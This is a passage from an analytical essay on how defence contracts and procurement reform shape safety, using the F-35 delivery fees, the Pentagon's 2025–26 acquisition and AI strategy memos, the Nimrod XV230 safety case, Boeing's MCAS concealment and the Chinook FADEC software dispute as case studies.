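Here *r* is how much the repair lowers the chance of an accident, and *L* is what an accident would cost the firm. *C* is the firm's share of the repair bill, and *D* is what it loses by delivering late.

An invented example shows how much the contract can affect a firm's incentive to make a repair. The repair costs $4 million, and the resulting delay forfeits another $3 million if the contract offers on-time fees. The repair lowers the chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. An accident would cause $200 million of damage, of which the firm would bear $20 million through lost orders, lawsuits and penalties. The firm's expected saving from the repair is therefore 10 per cent of $20 million, or $2 million.

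| Contract (illustrative figures, $ million) | Firm's share of repair | On-time fee lost | Firm's total cost | Does a saving of 2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, no on-time fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cost-plus, with on-time fee | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Overruns shared equally, with on-time fee | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Fixed price, with on-time fee | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |

For the public, by contrast, the repair saves 10 per cent of $200 million, or $20 million, and costs $4 million. The public should want the repair unless going without the vehicles during the delay costs the troops more than $16 million, which is unlikely in peacetime but could easily be true in a war.

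To change the firm's decision on the fixed-price contract, a programme office would have to both pay for the repair and extend the deadline, because either step alone would still leave the firm with a loss. But the office would then be paying the firm to correct the firm's own mistake. Courts could get the same result by raising the firm's share of the accident's cost above $70 million.

Firms don't decide purely by this calculation. Engineers sometimes refuse to sign, and few managers would knowingly endanger soldiers for a fee. But the firm usually estimates *r* itself, and a manager with a deadline can persuade himself that it is small. A firm doesn't have to make the calculation if it hasn't looked for the fault.

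### Building the F-35 before finishing it

Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor for the F-35, began production in 2006, but the original development programme did not finish until March 2024, more than a decade late. Producing aircraft while still developing them, called concurrency, gets them to squadrons sooner. It also makes every fault found in testing more expensive to fix, because the firm has to correct aircraft it has already built as well as the design.

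When Lockheed wants to deliver aircraft that do not fully meet the contract's specifications, it files a major variance request. GAO found that Lockheed had filed such requests for every production lot, averaging about 40 per aircraft since the tenth lot in 2018. Some concerned parts that cracked, corroded or came loose too early. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 distinct requests remained open, a few of them after 15 years. The programme office can close a request by accepting the defect in return for something such as a lower price.

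Programme officials told GAO that most of the variances were low risk but could not produce data to support this. Their database did not record each variance's risk, expected repair cost or planned repair date. Those details were scattered across hundreds of documents. An official who had to accept the residual risk could not have learned the fleet's combined risk from these records.

The worst software trouble came with Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, a $1.9 billion upgrade that gives the aircraft a new main processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. The Block 4 modernisation adds new weapons, radar improvements and other capabilities, many of which cannot run without TR-3. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver all 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026, but it now plans to deliver a smaller set by 2031 at the earliest. The Block 4 cost estimate had grown from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion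 by 2021, when the programme last updated it.

Test pilots found that the TR-3 software did not start up reliably, and ground and flight tests revealed problems with the radar and cockpit displays. The American services refused to take the aircraft, so Lockheed parked them at its own facilities while it kept building more. In July 2024, faced with the prospect of more than 100 parked jets, the programme office began to accept them provisionally with cut-down software.

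In 2025 the defense secretary sharply cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the programme stabilised the software by disabling some combat functions that already worked on older F-35s. The services had not yet received any combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. DOT&E counts 158 TR-3 deliveries by the end of September 2025, while GAO counts 174 non-combat-capable ones by May, and neither explains the difference.

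Accepting the jets was defensible on safety grounds. The services knew that the aircraft could not fight and used them for training, so nobody relied on the missing functions. But accepting them weakened the buyer's bargaining position, because Lockheed could hand over unfinished aircraft and collect most of the price. The programme held back about $5 million per jet, which would come to about $870 million for 174 jets, until Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked.

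The older aircraft had software problems of their own. DOT&E compared the last three versions written for them:

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

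The one version that arrived on time left out some of what the programme had promised. A supplier can meet a deadline by cutting content, which may be the safest choice if the omitted part does not work. Operational testers found version 30R08 so bad that they stopped testing it in February 2024. In fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 more deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that regression testing, which checks that old functions still work after a change, was inadequate.

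When the mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to restart them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically and pilots have tended to under-report them, so the reliability figures overstate the software's stability. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in several successive annual reports.

### What the late-delivery fees bought

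Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. Its contract for production lots 12 to 14 let it earn part of the on-time fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, with the amount shrinking each day. It earned a large percentage of the fee available for lots 13 and 14. In all, the programme paid Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees while deliveries got later.

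For lots 15 to 17, officials projected that Lockheed would miss nearly all of the on-time fee because of TR-3. The programme office then changed the contract to redirect more than $100 million of the unearned fees to software laboratories and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. GAO objected that this gave Lockheed a second chance at money it would have lost, and that withholding the fee would have saved taxpayers millions.

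The change is harder to condemn on safety grounds. Firms find faults in software laboratories, and the programme office in effect paid for the repair and relaxed the penalty for delay, as it would have to do in the worked example above. But Lockheed also learned that missing a deadline may cost less than the penalty set in the contract.

The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had a different arrangement. It earned fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly hours down, and paid penalties for lateness. All 123 of its engines were late in 2024. It lost more than $10 million in penalties on lots 14 to 16 but still earned tens of millions in fees, because the reward for quick assembly outweighed the penalty for late delivery. The company seems to have put quick assembly first because the contract paid most for it.

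Asked about the findings, Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it was "dedicated to meeting our customer requirements" and was investing in digital methods to deliver faster. GAO made six recommendations, including that the Pentagon reconsider its use of the fees. The Pentagon agreed with four and partly agreed with the other two.

Neither GAO nor DOT&E links the fees to an accident or to a decision to skip a safety test, so the case is weak evidence that bonuses make aircraft dangerous. It is better evidence that a bonus can work poorly even when the goal is as easy to measure as a delivery date. Careful hazard analysis is much harder to measure, so a programme office that wants it should not expect a bonus to secure it.

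### Speed as the organising principle

On 7 November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), lists a strategy and three memos, on buying weapons, setting requirements and selling arms abroad. The memo on buying weapons blames slow delivery partly on scattered authority and on "broken incentives that reward completely satisfying every requirement and specification" (quoted by DefenseScoop) at the expense of delivering on time. The memo's central sentence is "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle", as quoted in a 2026 briefing by The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that advises the government on space programmes.

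A draft that Breaking Defense (2025) obtained before the announcement required every process, board and review to be justified by how it speeds up delivery. A safety review could pass that test if it prevented a fault that would later ground the fleet, but would struggle if it prevented a single fatal accident without saving any time. The F-35 contracts already rewarded firms that met their schedules and penalised delay. The draft would have done the same, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*.

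The overhaul groups related programmes into portfolios, each under a single executive. Blank (2026), who supports the change but thinks it insufficient, explains that each weapon previously had its own arrangements for requirements, testing and budgets. The executive can trade speed against performance and cost across the portfolio. Making one person clearly answerable for those trade-offs could help safety, though less so if the department judges that person mainly on delivery dates.

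The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a memo dated 9 January 2026, goes further. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. Benchmarks for "model objectivity" are also a primary criterion, but the memo includes no criterion for safety.

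The 30-day rule does not require every unit to adopt every new model, and a developer can do much of its own testing before release. The burden falls on integrators and military testers, who need to know how the model behaves inside a particular product and may not get access to it until the 30 days have begun. The rule also changes the size of *D* for the supplier, because a firm that asks for three months to check a new model could lose the sale, which is worth far more than an on-time fee.

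The memo also lists testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are department documents, not statutes, so as the memo is worded, the board could waive much of what they require. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers. In a speech about the strategy, reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks".

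This approach rests on the memo's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for a tool that summarises supply reports and wrong for one that proposes targets, but the memo applies it to both. The department will measure how quickly the strategy's leading projects deploy AI, and will base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The unclassified text does not call for a count of errors or near misses.

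Some of the memo's provisions should help safety. Programme managers must make suppliers document their interfaces well enough for another firm to connect its product without the prime contractor's help. This gives the buyer access to systems it could not previously inspect. The memo also calls for feedback from users "within days not years". That would meet the fifth requirement of adequate practice, provided someone acts on reports of danger as quickly as on requests for new features.

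### Is slow any safer?

Supporters of speed have a good case. Soldiers die because they lack equipment that is still in development, and no inquiry counts them. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), the Pentagon's major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Over that time, the $16 million point in the worked example, at which delay costs more than the fault, seems much easier to reach. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an essay in favour of the overhaul, calls for a shift from "compliance with endless regulations" to results in the field.

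The old procedures did not guarantee safety either. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the F-35 went through two decades of reviews and still flies with hundreds of open variances. A supplier that updates its software every few weeks can remove a dangerous fault in the next release, while under a slower system troops may live with it for years. DOT&E also wants contractor and government testing to be more closely integrated and to start earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. Testing this way lowers both *C* and *D* in the inequality, so a firm has less to lose by being careful.

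The Pentagon's own record gives critics their best reply to the November memo, which blames a system that rewards firms for meeting every specification. The department's largest fighter programme accepted aircraft that missed dozens of specifications, and they still came late, so strict compliance cannot be what delayed TR-3. Its processor design was immature, parts were short and the software was unstable, yet the programme kept planning for high production rates.

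GAO found the same pattern in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's rapid route for prototyping and fielding meant to take no more than five years. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Nine that started with several immature technologies had made limited progress in developing them, and some programmes were ending without producing anything troops could use. GAO recommended that such programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

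GAO's report is evidence that caution does not always slow a programme down. A programme that proves its technology first has fewer faults to repair late in development, so it less often has to choose between making a repair and meeting a deadline. The report does not show that fast programmes have more accidents, because GAO was assessing cost, schedule and development practice. GAO also observes that the Pentagon struggled to carry out its earlier reforms for speed, so development stayed about as slow as before.

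In 2020 the Pentagon set up a separate route for software, the Software Acquisition Pathway. A programme writes its plans for buying, testing, security and support, then releases the product in small increments with regular feedback from users. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two invented programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the planning phase. At each step they checked whether official guidance specified what the programme office should write or decide.

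The guidance covered general cybersecurity and modular development well. It was weak or missing on how to control training data, trace a model's history, decide when to retrain, and respond as performance drifts. Other Pentagon documents cover some of this, but the pathway's steps do not incorporate them, so each office has to work out what applies. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway instead of a separate process. Since their programmes were synthetic, they can show gaps in the instructions but not how often those gaps affect real offices, and an experienced office might fill them without being told to.

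The gaps affect what contractors do because bidders price what the buyer asks for. If the contract does not mention drift, a firm that includes two years of monitoring in its bid will look more expensive than a rival that leaves it out. That firm may lose the contract, or win it and have to pay for the monitoring itself.

### What suppliers want from the rules

Firms also try to change the rules that govern them. American contractors openly lobby Congress and the Pentagon, and their long-standing concerns include how much cost information they must disclose and how many government tests they must pass.

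Firms generally have to certify their cost data on large contracts awarded without competition, so that officials can judge the price. Commercial products are exempt because the market is assumed to have already set a fair price. The draft overhaul memo called for a commercial-first approach, which would exempt more purchases. Suppliers argue that special accounting rules keep out companies that sell mainly to civilians, and that investors will not risk money on a product if the government ties profit to cost. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* likewise aims to get more companies building military equipment and make it easier for new ones to join.

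More competition could improve safety. A firm that might lose the next order to a rival has more to fear from an accident, which raises *L*. But a market price means little when the military version of a product has only one customer. Without cost data, the programme office also cannot see how much of a bid pays for testing, so it may think a bid is efficient when the firm has skimped on safety work.

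Suppliers' interests differ on this. The AI memo's rule on open interfaces helps newer companies by making an established prime's components easier to replace, which weakens the primes' hold on the customer. The memo does not record which firms, if any, the department consulted. The overlap between suppliers' wishes and the overhaul does not prove that lobbying produced it, because GAO had also complained for years about slow programmes and overly prescriptive requirements.

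Suppliers say that government trials repeat testing they have already done and that nobody knows the product better than they do. DOT&E has accepted part of this argument. It plans to use contractors' own test data in its operational assessments and to work with industry on building diagnostics into software so that problems show up early. This could save months and catch more faults, but more of the evidence will come from firms that earn more by delivering sooner.

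## When the supplier writes the safety evidence

A programme office usually asks the company that built a weapon whether it is safe. Otherwise it would have to find other engineers to learn the product from scratch and repeat the analysis, which few military buyers have the staff or money to do. The supplier already has the drawings, the code, the test records and the people who remember why a part is where it is. A firm that has to write down why its product is safe may also discover that the product is unsafe while it can still change the design.

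Civil aviation takes this further. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. Military buyers have also relied on contractors' declarations about their own cybersecurity.

When the supplier writes the safety evidence, the people doing the work can miss a danger because they are aiming to produce a document. Somebody in the firm can also find the danger without the official who decides ever hearing of it. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft is mainly an example of the first failure, which is neglect, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner are examples of the second. The MAX is a civil aircraft, but Boeing is also a major defence contractor and had used an earlier version of the software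 involved in the crashes on a military tanker.

### A fire that needed no breakdown

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan when two warnings went off almost together, one for fire and one for smoke or hydraulic mist. The crew followed their emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the burning part of the lower fuselage. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

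The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he accepted the RAF board of inquiry's finding that escaped fuel had caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried air at about 400 degrees. The danger had built up through three design decisions. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

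The overflow would have come from a valve just forward of the duct. Fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through the joints. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that, on this account, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and nobody had flown or maintained the aircraft incorrectly. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way.

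The failure was in assurance, the work of checking a safety claim before people's lives depend on it. Software played no part in the fire, which makes the case more useful here. A hot pipe is far easier to understand than a flight computer, so the firms and officials involved could have understood everything they needed to know.

### Four years of paperwork

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod design, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third and finished in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

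According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the job took BAE four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base, RAF Kinloss, took part in it, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of the resulting errors:

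| What the safety case claimed | What was true of the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | Anyone who checked the design |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Flight crews |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Maintenance crews |
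| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance crews |

The false claim about fire suppression did extra harm because readers who believed it had little reason to ask how a fire might start in the area.

BAE also left much of the analysis unfinished. It marked 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, a fire caused by the duct, were in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE gave only a vague recommendation for further work.

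Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. In its own phase of the work, the team rated the duct fire "Tolerable".

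The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and thought they were writing down what everybody already knew. In November 2004, while the work was under way, part of the hot-air ducting burst on another Nimrod, but they still did not look again.

Budget pressure also played a part. *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the ministry told its logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for the aircraft. A 1998 airworthiness review had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. Notes of a meeting that September described its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's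 failures but did not excuse them. The ministry had contracted out work that its own staff were too stretched to do, or to check once it was done.

Some of Haddon-Cave's harsher language may partly reflect hindsight, but BAE had recorded the open hazards two years before the fire. Anyone who asked in 2004 what share of the hazards the company had closed would have learned that the safety case was unfinished.

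### The apologies and the new regulator

BAE first told reporters that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was fair, because enemy forces had kept investigators from examining the crash site properly and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But doubts about the source of the fuel do not explain why BAE handed over an unfinished analysis.

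On 29 October 2009, the day after Haddon-Cave's findings came out, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The apology did not mention deliberate concealment. Three weeks later BAE's chairman dismissed the review's conclusions, according to the headline of a Campaign Against Arms Trade statement, *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009).

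QinetiQ first said it needed time to digest the findings, then appointed a former High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to oversee its own investigation and assess how it organised its advisory work. The defence secretary apologised to the families, and the ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations.

The most important result was the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and support aircraft. Its rules bind civilian firms as well as the armed forces, and they require the people responsible for the risk to life to show in a safety case how they manage it. Haddon-Cave had wanted the services and the regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a large role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the aircraft was safe.

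The new regulator's own audits found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a safety case, especially while they were buying new equipment. Too many safety cases remained collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. Haddon-Cave nevertheless told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" if people used them to think. He also praised a list of common traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. Kelly considered the worst trap to be treating the document as the goal.

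### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. It fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

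Boeing originally intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it needed a second signal, high g-force, before acting. In 2016, after flight tests had shown similar handling trouble at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for the g-force signal. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down shortly after take-off, and MCAS could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

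Boeing had earlier built a more cautious MCAS for its KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force, which compared readings from two sensors. The airliner's version used only one, and it passed Boeing's safety analysis because the analysts assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and stop it within about four seconds. They treated the crew as a safeguard, much as the American standard treats the gunner who checks the module's targets.

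A simulator test in 2012 had already cast doubt on that assumption. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats this test as one of the clearest warnings that Boeing failed to pass on. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, in which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

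### Who knew about it

Pilots could have been a better safeguard if they had known that MCAS existed. But describing it in the manual might have led the FAA to require more training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, which would have come to $200 million for a fleet of 200. This gave Boeing a large financial incentive to avoid the requirement, much as a fee for on-time delivery gives a contractor an incentive to avoid delays.

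Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set training requirements agreed. They believed that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed conditions, and nobody told them that Boeing had just extended it beyond those conditions.

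Forkner seems not to have known either. He found out in November 2016, when MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, and he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He did not correct what he had told them. When airlines considered simulator training, he argued against it, and he wrote of one possible training requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Boeing persuaded airlines including Lion Air to do without the training.

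The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that even the chief project engineer, who was more senior than Forkner, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. At the FAA, test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. Knowledge of MCAS was spread across several offices, and the people deciding about training and certification did not have enough of it.

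Delegation should have helped, because the FAA had representatives inside Boeing, but they were Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. Some representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. The FAA had also handed approval of MCAS to Boeing when the agency's engineers had an outdated understanding of what the software could do.

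The same thing happened with a warning light. Boeing meant the light to alert pilots on every MAX when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta had to counteract MCAS because a newly installed sensor was giving a false reading. A third pilot riding along realised what was happening and told them to switch off power to the tail surface. After landing, the captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft. The next day's crew did not know about them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all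 189 people on board.

After the crash the FAA calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

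Whatever mistakes the pilots made, Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that crews would respond correctly, and it had left out of the manual the information that would have helped them do so. Boeing's defenders blamed the airlines and the pilots, and they had some evidence. Indonesian investigators rejected a Lion Air mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair, which showed a different aircraft. American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final accident report included too little about the crew's performance. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and in January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for the MAX.

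Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee argued that the regulatory system needs repair if two aircraft of a compliant design can crash within five months. Congress changed the law in December 2020, requiring manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems and giving the agency more say over who represents it inside a company.

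In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged, in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement and negotiated a guilty plea with the company, but a judge rejected it. After another settlement, the same judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

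### What each failure would have taken to prevent

BAE's reports recorded the open hazards, so the ministry already had what it needed from BAE to stop the Nimrod safety case. It also needed a competent official to read the reports, preferably one who had worked on a Nimrod and would have noticed that they referred to a fire suppression system the aircraft did not have.

Careful reading would have helped the FAA much less. Its training officials relied on an outdated description of MCAS, and a more diligent official with the same documents could still have approved the aircraft. The agency needed Boeing's engineers to tell it what had changed, or access to the test results.

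The two cases overlap more than this suggests. BAE also kept quiet about what it knew, if Haddon-Cave is right about the handover meetings. Boeing not only withheld information but also failed to properly re-examine the old assumption about pilots after it gave MCAS more power. One failure easily leads to the other, because a firm that has not checked its software carefully has a reason to avoid awkward questions.

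An engineer could have explained the Nimrod's hot pipe or the MAX's single sensor to a minister in five minutes, so neither case supports the idea that complexity made the accident unavoidable. Both are the kind of accident Perrow attributed to ordinary, preventable mistakes.

### If the supplier cannot see the hazard either

Neither aircraft had a learned component, but the way such components work suggests that not looking will be the more common failure when a new product first enters service.

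An engineer could have found the Nimrod's pipe in the drawings or under the floor, but a target-recognition module's weakness doesn't show up in its drawings or hardware. If the module on the armoured vehicle's gun mistakes a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier, nobody at the supplier will know unless someone has tested it with that ambulance. Without that test, the supplier can truthfully write that it knows of no such hazard. For ordinary equipment, such a statement at least implies that somebody examined the design, but for a learned component it may mean only that nobody ran the test.

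A supplier can also fill a document easily, because a computer can run the module on a hundred thousand stored pictures overnight and tabulate the results. Haddon-Cave complained that authors made safety cases long partly to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor". A buyer facing 600 pages of accuracy scores may not notice that every picture came from the same two test ranges.

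Another of Kelly's traps is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after finishing the design, when a serious finding would mean an expensive redesign. An integrator that buys a ready-made model is in that position from the first day because it cannot retrain the model. It therefore has a strong reason to explain away the weaknesses it finds.

Failing to share what is known about a product becomes more dangerous once it is in service and the supplier starts to update it. MCAS kept its name when it was given more authority, and people went on making decisions based on the old description. Retraining can also change a module's behaviour while its description stays the same, even though no engineer has decided to give it more authority. Someone may notice that the new version does worse in snow and mention it to a colleague, but the people who wrote the training manual may work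 for another company and never hear of it.

There are also more points at which information can fail to be passed on. The person who sorted the training pictures may know that none showed a vehicle at night, the developer may know which tests an earlier version failed, and the integrator may know that the camera on the vehicle differs from the one in the trials. Each fact might seem minor to the person who knows it. Boeing failed to get information about MCAS from its engineers to its own chief technical pilot, and a chain of three or four firms with trade secrets to protect is unlikely to share information better.

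The two problems need different contract clauses. To make a supplier look for hazards, the programme office can ask the soldiers who will use the gun to list situations that worry them, and pay for trials of each one. To make the supplier share what it learns, the office can demand the results of every test, including those on abandoned versions, and require a fresh hazard analysis whenever the module's behaviour changes. It can also give the supplier's engineers a way to report concerns directly to the government. The FAA had a similar channel through its representatives at Boeing, but Boeing paid the salaries of the people who were supposed to check its work.

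## Independent testers, and what happens when they are overruled or cut

An engineer who finds a fault in his own firm's product has to report it to people who will lose money by fixing it. An independent tester works for neither the firm nor the programme office, so he loses nothing by reporting a bad result. Developers mostly check that software meets its specification, but an independent tester can also give it to tired soldiers or attack it as an enemy would. For a learned component, such tests may be the only way to find a weakness that the supplier never looked for.

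Besides independence, testers need access to the product, people who understand it, and enough time. QinetiQ was independent, but it signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports.

Even good testers can usually only report what they find. In Britain and the United States, somebody else decides whether troops get the equipment. This makes sense, because a tester with a veto would take the blame for an accident but not for the deaths of soldiers who went without a helicopter, and so would probably reject equipment too often. But it also lets officials overrule a tester who is right.

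### The Chinook's engine software

The Mk 2 upgrade to the RAF's Chinook transport helicopters added a computer system called FADEC (full authority digital engine control), which controlled how much fuel each engine received. It had a primary lane and a backup, the reversionary lane.

The system had already failed in a ground test, according to Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989*. Testers disconnected a sensor signal to imitate damage from small-arms fire while another sensor was already showing a problem. With no signal from either sensor, the software should have held the fuel supply steady. Instead, it wrongly registered a drop in engine speed and increased the fuel supply. One engine surged out of control, and the rotors spun at up to 140 per cent of their normal speed, causing millions of pounds' worth of damage.

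Boscombe Down, the Ministry of Defence's aircraft test centre, was due to start release trials of the Mk 2 in late summer 1993. Its normal procedure for safety-critical software included a mathematical analysis of the code. A contractor, EDS-Scicon, began this analysis but stopped after 17 per cent of the code because it was finding so many anomalies. A Boscombe Down memo printed in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* lists 21 "category one" and 153 "category two" anomalies. If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program would have had about 1,000. An anomaly is not always a fault that could stop an engine, and some may have been only mismatches between the code and its documentation. But Boscombe Down called one of them "positively dangerous", because the software relied on an undocumented and unproved feature of the processor.

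EDS put its findings to Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty*, EDS was dissatisfied with some of the answers because they always implied that neither the code nor the documents needed to change.

Another Boscombe Down memo, published in Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash*, summarised the test centre's main concerns. Nobody could independently verify the software, and it contained "illegal code" with unknown effects, even in safety-critical areas. The testers objected that no outsider could check the supplier's claim of safety, though they did not claim to have found a fault that would bring down a helicopter. Adequate practice requires evidence that a second person can examine.

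Boscombe Down wanted the suppliers to rewrite the Chinook's software, and refused to endorse the aircraft as airworthy without a rewrite. The ministry overruled the test centre. Computer Weekly told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the ministry did so because the RAF had a record low number of Chinooks available for operations and a rewrite would have disrupted the upgrade timetable. It said another reason was that senior RAF officers thought Boscombe Down was exaggerating and did not want to give in to it. At the time, the ministry was taking legal action against the system's suppliers, claiming that they had not designed the software to military or civil avionics standards.

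Computer Weekly campaigned on the case for years, so this is a critic's account, though it cites an internal memo from June 1994. The shortage of helicopters was a legitimate reason to accept some risk. But the ministry's belief that the testers were exaggerating was a technical judgement, made when the analysts had examined roughly a sixth of the software.

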